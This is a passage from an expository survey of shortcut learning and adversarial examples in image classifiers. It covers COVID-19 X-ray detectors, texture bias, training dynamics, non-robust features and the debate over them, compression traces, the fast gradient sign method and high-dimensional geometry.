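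COVID-19 detectors provided a more extreme case two years later. Many groups trained them on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources correlated perfectly with the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a dataset the same way, with 408 positive images, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. They also assembled a second dataset in which the positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain.

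Networks trained on either collection had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same collection. On the other collection, DeGrave and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other. Drawing both kinds of image from one region had not prevented the failure. The published images might have shown sicker lungs, which would make the two tasks different, so the researchers tried counting Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained.

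Researchers also edited a COVID-negative X-ray, replacing its left-or-right marker with one from a positive image. The network's estimated chance of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size, only 4 had a larger effect when swapped. This is stronger evidence that the network relied on the marker than a drop in accuracy, because the lungs in the image had not changed, but it comes from a single pair of images.

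Testing at another hospital would catch many such shortcuts, but some also work there. The patient's position in the frame differed between positive and negative images in both collections, so a network that used it would also score better on the outside test. Zech's group describes a similar risk with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a chest tube, so many of the positive images show tubes. A network that detects tubes could score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

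How people assemble the data matters more than how many images they have. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested four COVID-19 collections for telltale differences in sharpness and contrast. It found them in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in the three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason so few COVID-19 models were fit for clinical use, and offers software to screen X-ray collections before training.

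### Texture against shape

A cue can also belong to the object itself. From 2018 onwards, several groups, including Geirhos's, found that networks trained on ImageNet often identify objects by local texture, such as fur or skin, whereas people rely mainly on overall shape. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) describes this work and gives the example of a hairless cat that a network mistakes for an elephant because of its skin.

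Ordinary photographs don't reveal whether a network recognizes cats by shape or by texture, because things with the shape of a cat nearly always have the fur of a cat. Testing this requires an image in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. A person will call it a cat, but a network that relies on texture will call it an elephant.

Texture is less clearly an accidental correlation than a metal token is. It predicts the label in new photographs from almost any source, and an elephant's skin is part of the elephant. It counts as accidental only if the task is to recognise things by shape, as people do. Either way, a network that relies on texture will fail on a line drawing or a bronze statue. Other predictive patterns are harder to judge because people can't see them.

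### Why training favours the easier cue

In the bird example, the background rule scored better on the training data, which is enough for a network to learn it. Networks also rely on an accidental cue when the intended rule would score better. Tsoy and Konstantinov ran a milder version of their experiment, matching the background to the bird in 15 of every 16 images and choosing it at random in the rest. About 3% of backgrounds then contradicted the label, since half of the random ones matched by chance. ConvNeXt-T misclassified only 0.8% of the birds when trained on clean data, so the bird was a more reliable cue than the background. Training on the skewed data still raised its error rate to 3.7%.

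The usual explanation is simplicity bias, meaning that training tends to find a simple rule before a complicated one and sometimes stops there. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* adds that a network may rely on a cue because it is less noisy than the intended features, and that large networks can memorise the examples that don't fit the cue instead of learning from them. It also mentions cases that simplicity bias doesn't explain, in which networks rely on an accidental cue that is no easier to learn than the intended features.

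Li and colleagues trained a network to tell digits below 5 from the rest in a coloured version of MNIST, where the colour, red or green, served as a shortcut. The network learned the colour almost at once and the digits only later. Smaller training batches, which make each training step more random, reduced its reliance on colour.

A cue learned early can slow the learning of every other feature because of how the loss works. With cross-entropy, each example pulls on the network with a strength equal to the probability the network still gives to the wrong label. In the example of the 1,000 birds, suppose that some feature of the bird itself always predicts the right label. At the start the network gives each label a probability of one half, so each photograph pulls towards that feature with strength 0.5, for a total of 500.

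Suppose the network has learned the background rule and gives 95% probability to whatever the background indicates. The 950 matching photographs each pull with strength 0.05, for a total of 47.5. The 50 exceptions each pull with strength 0.95, which also totals 47.5. These two totals cancel for the background because they pull in opposite directions, so the network's reliance on it stops growing. They pull in the same direction for the bird feature and add up to 95, so the network keeps learning about birds, but the pull is less than a fifth of what it was. It would be about a fiftieth if there were only 5 exceptions and the network gave 99.5% probability to whatever the background indicates.

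Half of that remaining pull comes from the exceptions. A large network can fit them by memorising 50 pictures, as seems to have happened with the 56 waterbirds on land.

### A theorem about a hidden pattern and an obvious cue

The arithmetic assumes that the network learns the background first. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) proves that this happens in a small artificial setting, and follows the training from start to finish.

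Each input is a list of d numbers, all of them +1 or −1. The label y = −x₁x₂ is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. The third number, x₃, agrees with the label with probability 1 − λ, so a small λ means a strong accidental correlation. The other d − 3 numbers are coin tosses.

The first two numbers determine the label completely, but neither carries any information about it alone, and no weighted sum of the inputs can compute it. A network with four hidden units can, because

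(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|) / 2

equals +1 when the two differ and −1 when they are equal, and two units are enough for each absolute value. The intended rule is therefore available and never wrong. The cue is right only most of the time, but a single weight on x₃ is enough to use it.

The network in the theorem has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces a negative sum with zero, and multiplies the result by an output weight. Training starts from small random weights and adjusts both layers together with step size η. Each step uses a fresh batch of examples, so no example repeats and memorisation plays no part.

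Training begins with a very short phase of about √(log d / d) / η steps. At random initialization, the weight on x₃ and the output weight have opposite signs in about half the units, so those units push the answer away from the cue. By the end of this phase, the two weights have the same sign in every unit.

Over the next log log d / η steps or so, the weight on x₃ grows exponentially. Training pushes every unit steadily towards x₃, with a strength proportional to 1/2 − λ. The part of each unit that detects the XOR pattern also grows exponentially, but its initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. This is because a unit learns about the pattern only from inputs where x₁ and x₂ determine whether its sum is positive, and such inputs are rare when the sum includes d − 3 other random bits. By the end of this phase, the network's answer is x₃ on nearly all inputs.

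The last phase takes up most of the training. Let γ measure how strongly the network favours the answer that x₃ gives, and let ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)) be the matching probability. The weight w₃ on the cue then changes at each step by roughly

η · w₃ · (1 − λ − ψ(γ))

As with the bird photographs, growth slows as the network's confidence in the cue approaches the cue's actual reliability. Meanwhile, the growth of the XOR part is multiplied by e^(−γ), so the cue now suppresses a pattern that was only slow to develop in the previous phase.

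LaBonte and Muthukumar call the inputs where x₃ agrees with the label the majority group and the others the minority group. They prove that after about log d / η steps, with high probability, accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority and at most d^(−C) on the minority, where C is a large constant. As d grows, these accuracies tend to 1 and 0. Margalit Glasgow showed in 2024 that a network of this kind learns XOR from about the same number of examples when the cue is absent. So the cue prevents the network from learning a rule it could otherwise have learned.

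The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, and only the last phase depends on this condition. In that phase, the weight on x₃ keeps growing only while e^(−γ) is larger than λ. Since γ rises to about log log d, e^(−γ) falls to about 1/log d. The exceptions must therefore become rarer as the inputs get longer. The theorem doesn't cover a collection like the bird photographs, in which a fixed 5% of backgrounds disagree, however large the images are.

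### When the exceptions stay common

The results for a constant λ come from simulations and a simplified calculation, and are presented as preliminary. With inputs of 100 numbers and λ = 0.1, the XOR pattern stayed suppressed. With a larger λ, the weight on x₃ rose, overshot and fell back. After about 500 steps several units began to learn the pattern, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. It still had not unlearned the cue, because some units specialised in the pattern and others in x₃.

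The calculation concerns a single idealised unit. Its weight on the cue settles at √γ*, where γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ). From then on the XOR part grows at the rate

R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ)γ*

and eventually overtakes the cue. For λ = 0.05 the factor 2λ(1 − λ) is 0.095, the same leftover pull of 95 per 1,000 as in the bird example. Rare exceptions make for a long wait. If the XOR part starts at 0.01, cutting the exceptions from 5% to 0.5% makes it take between five and six times as long to overtake.

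These results suggest that stopping early is risky, and that a network that seems to have settled on a shortcut may only need more training. They don't show how much more a real image network would need. Its training set is finite, so it can memorise the exceptions to the shortcut before it learns anything from them. On Waterbirds, ResNet-50 reached perfect training accuracy while its accuracy on the worst group was still 60%, which suggests that this happens.

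### Where in the network the shortcut sits

Tsoy and Konstantinov also measured which layers are responsible. They divided each of four vision networks into six consecutive blocks and trained copies in parallel on clean and skewed images. Some copies were hybrids, with early blocks from a network trained on one kind of image and later blocks trained on the other. Comparing the hybrids' errors shows how much each part contributes.

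In their summary, shallow layers mostly encode the accidental cue and deep layers mostly forget the intended features. No single block was responsible for the whole effect. The location of the encoding depended on the cue, so "shallow" is relative. When the cue was a digit blended strongly into the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures, a small vision transformer did about 80% of the encoding in its second and third blocks. When the task was to judge hair colour and the cue was the person's gender, all four networks did about 60% of it in the fifth of six blocks.

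In one experiment on Waterbirds with the stronger skew, only the last layer learned from clean images, on top of blocks that had learned from skewed ones. This removed between 67% and 80% of the extra errors. The earlier blocks had therefore kept most of what the network needed to recognise the birds, but the last layer had not been using it. In the opposite hybrid, where only the last layer learned from skewed images, almost no extra errors appeared. The failure therefore requires both earlier layers that make the background easy to read and a last layer that relies on it. This fits the XOR simulations, where units for the cue and units for the intended pattern coexisted, and it is one reason some remedies retrain only the last layer.

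## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Some patterns that predict a photograph's label are too faint or too fine for people to notice, unlike a metal token or a grassy background. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks learn these patterns, as they learn backgrounds, because ordinary training rewards any cue that lowers the average loss. An attacker can then fool the network by altering the patterns. If they are right, shortcuts and adversarial examples both arise because the network relies on something that predicts the label in its data but that people wouldn't use.

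### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions are for a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. The researchers scale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. They call a feature ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

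where E is the average over images x and labels y from the source. A useful feature therefore tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if it still predicts the label after an attacker has picked the worst permitted perturbation δ for each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its average falls below zero under attack, which means the attacker can reverse the feature's correlation with the label.

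Ilyas described such a feature to Communications of the ACM as a very faint pattern that indicates the true class. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour picture varies independently by about 0.1. A fixed pattern of pluses and minuses, with a strength of 0.01, is added for one class and subtracted for the other. No single number is enough to identify the class. But a feature that adds up all 3,072 numbers, using the pattern's signs, shifts by about 31 up or down depending on the class, while random variation moves it by only about 5.5. After scaling, E[y · f(x)] is about 0.98, so the feature is nearly perfect. A perturbation of 0.02 per number, about five brightness steps, turns one class's pattern into the other's and changes E[y · f(x)] to −0.98. If the pattern had a strength of 0.2, the same perturbation would only lower E[y · f(x)] from about 1 to 0.9.

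### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a random target class and searched for a small perturbation that made the network choose that class. The perturbation's l2 norm could be at most 0.5, which averages out to about two brightness steps per number in the image. They then labeled the altered image with the target class, so a photograph that still looked like a cat might be labeled "truck". Finally, they trained a new network on only the altered images and tested it on the normal test set of unaltered, correctly labeled photographs.

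The new network scored 63.3% on real photographs. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new one would have learned nothing about real photographs and scored about 10%, the level of guessing.

In a second version, the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". This test is harder because the visible features now predict the training label perfectly but give the wrong answer on the test set. A network that had learned the shape of a cat would call every cat in the test set a deer. The new network still labelled 43.7% of the test images correctly and gave the shifted label for only 16.2%. The researchers repeated both versions on ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes.

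| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNet (nine classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

These patterns helped the new networks classify 10,000 images they had never seen, so the patterns are not flukes of a finite sample. The two CIFAR-10 networks also scored 55% (random targets) and 44% (fixed targets) on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later. The patterns predict the label in new data, and are accidental only in the sense that they mean nothing to people. The experiment doesn't show how the patterns got into the photographs. If the way people collected the data left a trace in both the training and the test images, that trace would generalise in the same way.

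### A training set with fewer fragile patterns

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, building a "robustified" training set that contains mainly robust features. They started from a network that had gone through adversarial training, meaning training on perturbed inputs chosen to be as hard as possible for the current model. Such a network should have learned to ignore most non-robust features. For each training image x, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps to

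minimise over x_r: ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂

where x_r is the image they were adjusting and g(x) is the list of numbers in the network's last layer before the output. The finished image received the label of x. Any pattern that the robust network ignores should stay as it was in the randomly chosen image, so it won't predict the new label.

They then trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the whole procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

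| Training set and method | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Normal images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robustified images, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Control images, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The networks in the last two rows had the same kind of training, so the difference in robustness comes from the images. The fragility of ordinary networks therefore can't be entirely due to their design or to gradient descent.

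Later tests found much less robustness. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on their own robustified datasets and attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. In one test with an l-infinity budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 12.4%. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured 2.0% at a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They also found that robustified images still contain non-robust features, which would explain much of the gap.

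### Why the same examples fool different networks

Szegedy's group found in 2013 that adversarial examples can transfer even between networks trained on separate sets of images. Non-robust features could explain this. They are patterns in the data, so two networks trained on different samples from the same source will probably learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses those features will make both networks misclassify images.

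Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. They trained each design on the fixed-target set, which they had made with a ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on normal test images. They also trained each design normally and measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled it. The examples more often fooled the designs that had learned more from the fixed-target set. This is what one would expect if transfer depends on shared features, but five designs are too few to settle the matter.

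### Leaked features and leaked labels

The results surprised many researchers, and the online journal Distill invited some of them to check the work. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were sceptical at first, but each reproduced the effect with his own code. Two others, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks, treated non-robust features as a special case of networks relying on superficial correlations, which is also how shortcuts are usually explained.

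Goh was concerned that visible features might have leaked into the random-target set. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can move it by 0.1. Random labels remove the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack then pushes the feature slightly towards the target class in every image. This creates a weak correlation that a new network can learn and apply to real photographs.

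To measure the leak, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on only ten simple, provably robust features. With the random-target set, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 10% for guessing. (Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that matches the ImageNet result; the CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%.) More complex robust features could have leaked too, so 23.5% is a lower bound. With the fixed-target set, the same classifier scored 6.8%, worse than guessing. The 63.3% from the random-target set therefore overstates what non-robust features can do alone, and the 43.7% from the fixed-target set is better evidence.

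Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labeled images even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it mislabeled, with those wrong labels. A new network trained on these unaltered images scored 49.7% on the normal test set. Wallace concluded that both experiments are forms of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs.

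In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that features pass from one network to the other, but argue that this supports their view, because the second network could not do well by copying the first network's features if those features didn't work on real photographs. The two experiments also choose wrong labels differently. In Wallace's set, the choice carries information, since a horse in a green field might become a "frog" because the first network associates green with frogs. In the fixed-target set, the true class alone determines the wrong label, so anything useful that the second network learns from the first must come through the perturbation.

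### Adversarial examples with no useful feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples of a different kind. He trained ten extra networks of the same design as the target network f, and looked for a perturbed image x′ that minimised

loss(f, x′, target class) + average over the ten networks of loss(fᵢ, x′, true class)

The first term makes the image fool f. The second keeps the other ten networks correct, so the search avoids any pattern they share with f. He then made a fixed-target training set from these examples and another from ordinary adversarial examples, and trained a new network on each.

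| Attack | Fools f | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy after training on the examples: true labels | Same, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, l-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, l-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, l2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, l2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's adversarial examples fooled their target network almost every time but hardly transferred to other networks. A new network trained on them learned nothing useful about real photographs. It learned the visible features instead, and labelled cats as deer. These perturbations aren't accidental correlations in any sense, because they exploit a peculiarity of one network rather than a correlation in the data.

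Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, enough that fixing the "bugs" in networks won't eliminate the problem. They add that Nakkiran's result strengthens their account of transfer, since the examples that don't transfer are also the ones from which networks learn nothing. They also claim that networks can rely more on non-robust features than on visible ones, but this depends on the set-up. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with ordinary l-infinity attacks, the new network gave the shifted label more often than the true one.

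Nakkiran also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can construct a fragile one that agrees with it on all real images, for instance by adding a component that matters only for perturbed images. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows such mixtures, but argue that mixtures can't explain their results, because an attack on a mixture would flip only the useless component. The new network would then learn the visible component with the wrong label and fail the normal test.

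Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples from a task that has no fragile features. The images were entirely black or white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear rule withstands perturbations of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was still robust after a single pass through the data. Once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the labels, it could be fooled by perturbations of 0.01 on nearly all test images. The fragility came from memorising the wrong labels, and chance determined which images had them, so in this case the fragility does come from flukes of a finite sample.

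Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind of example is. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random seeds and compared the copies' average output on each image before and after the attack. If the output barely changed, they counted the example as a bug in the attacked network. A sizeable share of the CIFAR-10 examples made with very small perturbations were bugs. Most examples made with larger perturbations changed the copies' output too, which suggests that the attack had altered features that all the networks used.

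The bugs were also fragile. When the researchers randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured examples made by Nakkiran's method, 85.7% went back to their original label, whereas 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong label. This measure identifies bugs by their failure to transfer, so it can't independently test whether shared features cause transfer.

### Do the patterns help other kinds of training?

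All of these networks learned from labels, but Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features also help networks that learn without labels. They used the matching procedure described above to make one set of images with mainly robust features and another with mainly non-robust features. They trained networks on each set by four methods: ordinary training with labels, matching different versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. Finally, they trained a simple linear classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with normal images.

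On CIFAR-10, the robust set scored at least 0.791 with every method, but the non-robust set scored as low as 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the lowest scores were 0.672 for the robust set and 0.134 for the non-robust set. Adversarial examples transferred well between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same.

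Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts peculiar to one training method rather than "real" features. Their meaning of "shortcut" differs from the other sense of the word, a rule that fails when a correlation in the data breaks. Their conclusion is consistent with the original definition, which only requires a feature to predict the label. A faint pattern could do that without helping a network fill in a missing patch. But the result limits the explanation of transfer, because networks trained on the same data share non-robust features mainly when they also learn in similar ways.

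The philosopher Cameron Buckner points out in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) that a predictive pattern may be an artifact of the process that detects it, rather than random noise or a property of the object. A lens flare, for example, indicates where the light source is, although the lens produces the flare. Buckner proposes looking for the same feature with many different learning methods, because a feature that many of them find is less likely to be an artifact. By that standard, the findings of Li and colleagues suggest that some non-robust features are artifacts of training with labels.

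### Fragile features under distribution shift

If the two failures share a cause, features that an attacker can reverse should also lead to errors when the source of the images changes. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, tested this on five collections of small medical images. They first repeated the random-target experiment. A network trained only on the altered images scored 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Because the targets were random, leaked visible features may account for part of these scores.

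The researchers then used adversarial training to discourage non-robust features. On tissue slides, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, but accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images rose from 24.9% to 45.8%. On retinal scans, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.6% on ordinary images and rose from 27.7% to 60.9% on degraded ones. Adversarial training gave the best result on degraded images in every collection except the pneumonia X-rays. These patterns are accidental in the same sense as those in CIFAR-10. The researchers degraded the images artificially, so the study doesn't show how accuracy would change on images from another hospital.

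Non-robust features can cause mistakes even on unaltered photographs. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of standard test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' errors to non-robust features.

### Traces of compression and camera settings

Invisible patterns can also come from how people take and save photographs. JPEG discards fine detail to save space, and the amount it discards depends on a quality setting and on how coarsely it stores colour. Camera settings such as aperture and exposure also leave faint traces. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (August 2026) reported in *Invisible Shortcuts* that networks use these traces as shortcuts.

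They measured how strongly JPEG settings are associated with labels in ImageNet, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The value was 0.047 in the usual version with 1,000 classes and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000. For camera settings, they used LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. In a sample of 6.4 million pictures, the association between topic and camera settings was 0.255. Some of these links are easy to understand. Pictures with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because the photographer stands far from the players.

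Like the correlations in the hospital X-rays, those in this study arise from how people make and collect pictures. But the traces are as hard to see as non-robust features, and they show one way such features could get into a dataset. The study did not include adversarial attacks, so it is still an open question whether adversarial perturbations exploit these traces.

To test cause and effect, the researchers assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class and recompressed every training picture. Each picture received its class's setting with probability p and a random one otherwise, so Cramér's V was roughly p. They then trained a ResNet-50 at several values of p between 0 and 100%.

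Weak correlations did not noticeably affect accuracy on the original test photographs, but accuracy fell as the correlation grew stronger. When the researchers compressed the test photographs by the same rule as the training ones, accuracy rose instead. As with the pneumonia detectors, a test set from the same source would have hidden the damage. At 100% correlation, the network's internal representation grouped pictures from two example classes by JPEG setting and mixed the classes almost completely. Networks trained with stronger JPEG correlations also became more sensitive to resizing and to the type of camera, so they seem to have learned to use fine pixel traces in general.

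The researchers ran a similar test on LAION, selecting subsets of pictures to raise the association with camera settings to 0.396 or lower it to 0.166. Networks recognised objects most accurately when trained on the subset with the weakest association, and least accurately when trained on the one with the strongest.

The natural correlations in ImageNet have a much smaller effect than the strongest artificial ones. To measure the natural effect, the researchers classified each test picture by comparing it with labelled pictures. In one condition, the labelled pictures of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test picture. In the other, the pictures of the wrong classes did. For a ResNet-50 trained on normal ImageNet, accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points between the two conditions. The researchers found similar gaps for resizing and camera type, and tried two ways of reducing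 them.

| Remedy | Ordinary accuracy | Gap from JPEG setting (points) | Gap from resizing (points) | Gap from camera type (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Extra image changes in training | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Added linear layer | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The extra image changes were random blurring, colour shifts and conversion to greyscale, which make fine traces unreliable during training. The second remedy adds one linear layer to the output of a finished network. A small classifier learns to guess the JPEG setting from the new layer. The layer then learns to reduce the classifier to random guessing while changing the original representation as little as possible. These two steps alternate ten times. The layer trained only on JPEG settings, but it also reduced the gaps for resizing and camera type.

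Both remedies can help with other kinds of distribution shift. Adding the image changes to a ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy on artistic renditions of objects from 34.5% to 37.7% and on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%, but on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs only from 44.2% to 45.0%. Some of the gain on sketches may come from the network relying less on colour, rather than less on traces of compression or cameras, because the training included greyscale pictures. The added layer tended to help networks most sensitive to these traces the most, and it sometimes made less sensitive ones, such as DINOv2, slightly worse.

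## Linearity and high-dimensional geometry

The non-robust features explanation attributes adversarial examples to the data. Other explanations attribute them to the shape of the function a network computes, or to the number of inputs. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, which just add up weighted inputs.

### How small changes add up

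A linear classifier with n inputs computes a score w · x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and its label depends on whether the score is above or below a threshold. A perturbation δ changes the score to

w · (x + δ) = w · x + w · δ

Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one, so δ = ε · sign(w). The score then rises by

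ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the l1 norm, is the sum of the weights ignoring their signs. If the weights have an average size of m, the rise is εmn. It grows in proportion to the number of inputs, although no single input changes by more than ε.

Suppose a linear model has 1,000 inputs with weights of +0.1 or −0.1, and each input shifts by 0.02. If every shift has the same sign as its weight, each contributes 0.002 and the score moves by 2.0. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by about √1000 × 0.002, or 0.06. The two perturbations have the same l-infinity and l2 norms, but the aligned one moves the score about 32 times as far. Random noise would need a strength of about 0.63 per input to typically move the score by 2.0.

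The linear account explains the gap between noise and attack that Szegedy's group measured. It doesn't explain which directions are sensitive, because those depend on the weights learned in training. It also doesn't show that 2.0 is a large change. A shift of 0.02 per input can reverse a small difference between the classes but not a large one, so we still need to explain why classifiers depend on small differences, and non-robust features might be the reason.

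### The fast gradient sign method

Deep networks aren't linear, but many of their units are linear over wide ranges, because that makes networks easier to train. Over a short distance, the loss is roughly

loss(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ loss(θ, x, y) + g · δ

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This is the linear case again with g in place of w, so the most damaging change is about

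δ = ε · sign(g)

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method, which takes one gradient calculation per image. They tested it on a linear classifier and on maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums.

| Classifier | Images | ε | Errors | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
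| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 (rescaled) | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These figures are mainly of historical interest, since later attacks take many steps and cause more errors. The MNIST budget is also large, about eight times the usual 8/255 for colour images. People could still read the digits easily, because nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank paper.

The success of a single step supports the linear account, since a step in a straight line should often fail if the loss curved sharply. In a control experiment that also supports it, a maxout network trained with random changes of ±ε to every pixel still had an error rate of 86.2% on the attack, which is consistent with random changes mostly canceling out.

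Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain transfer. They suggested that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial image, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The figure was only 54.3% for the maxout network and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. The RBF network got 55.4% of the adversarial digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. RBF networks generalise poorly, however, and the researchers had trouble training deeper ones.

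### Does every classifier have errors nearby?

A more ambitious explanation is that any classifier with enough inputs must have adversarial examples, whatever its shape. It relies on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. Let μ(A) be the probability that a random point falls in a set A, and let A_ε be all the points within a distance ε of A. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) gives the standard definition of the concentration function:

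α(ε) = the largest value of 1 − μ(A_ε) over all sets A with μ(A) ≥ 1/2

α(ε) is the largest fraction of the space that can lie further than ε from a set covering half of it. In many high-dimensional spaces, this fraction shrinks exponentially as ε grows.

On a globe of radius 1, the northern hemisphere and a strip of width 0.1 below the equator cover about 55% of the surface. On a unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, a half-sphere and a strip of the same width cover at least 99.6%. This follows from a bound that *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) applies to classifiers. If a class covers no more than half of the sphere, the other classes cover at least half, so nearly every point in that class is close to a point with a different label.

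Real images fill neither a sphere nor a cube evenly, so the theorems include a number U for how tightly a class clusters. It is the highest density the class reaches anywhere, compared with an even spread. For images with pixels between 0 and 1 and an l2 budget of ε, a random image from the class is either misclassified or within ε of a different label with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

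If the images filled the cube evenly, U would be 1 and a budget of 1 would be enough for 99.97% of them, but such images would look like television static. Suppose a class of small colour pictures uses only half the brightness range for each of its 3,072 numbers, and fills that smaller cube evenly. U is then 2 to the power 3,072, and the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18, which is equivalent to changing every number by a third of the full brightness range. The CIFAR-10 experiments on non-robust features used an l2 budget of 0.5. Real photographs are much more clustered than the pictures in this example, since neighbouring pixels tend to match. For l-infinity budgets, the bound on the cube usually guarantees nothing.

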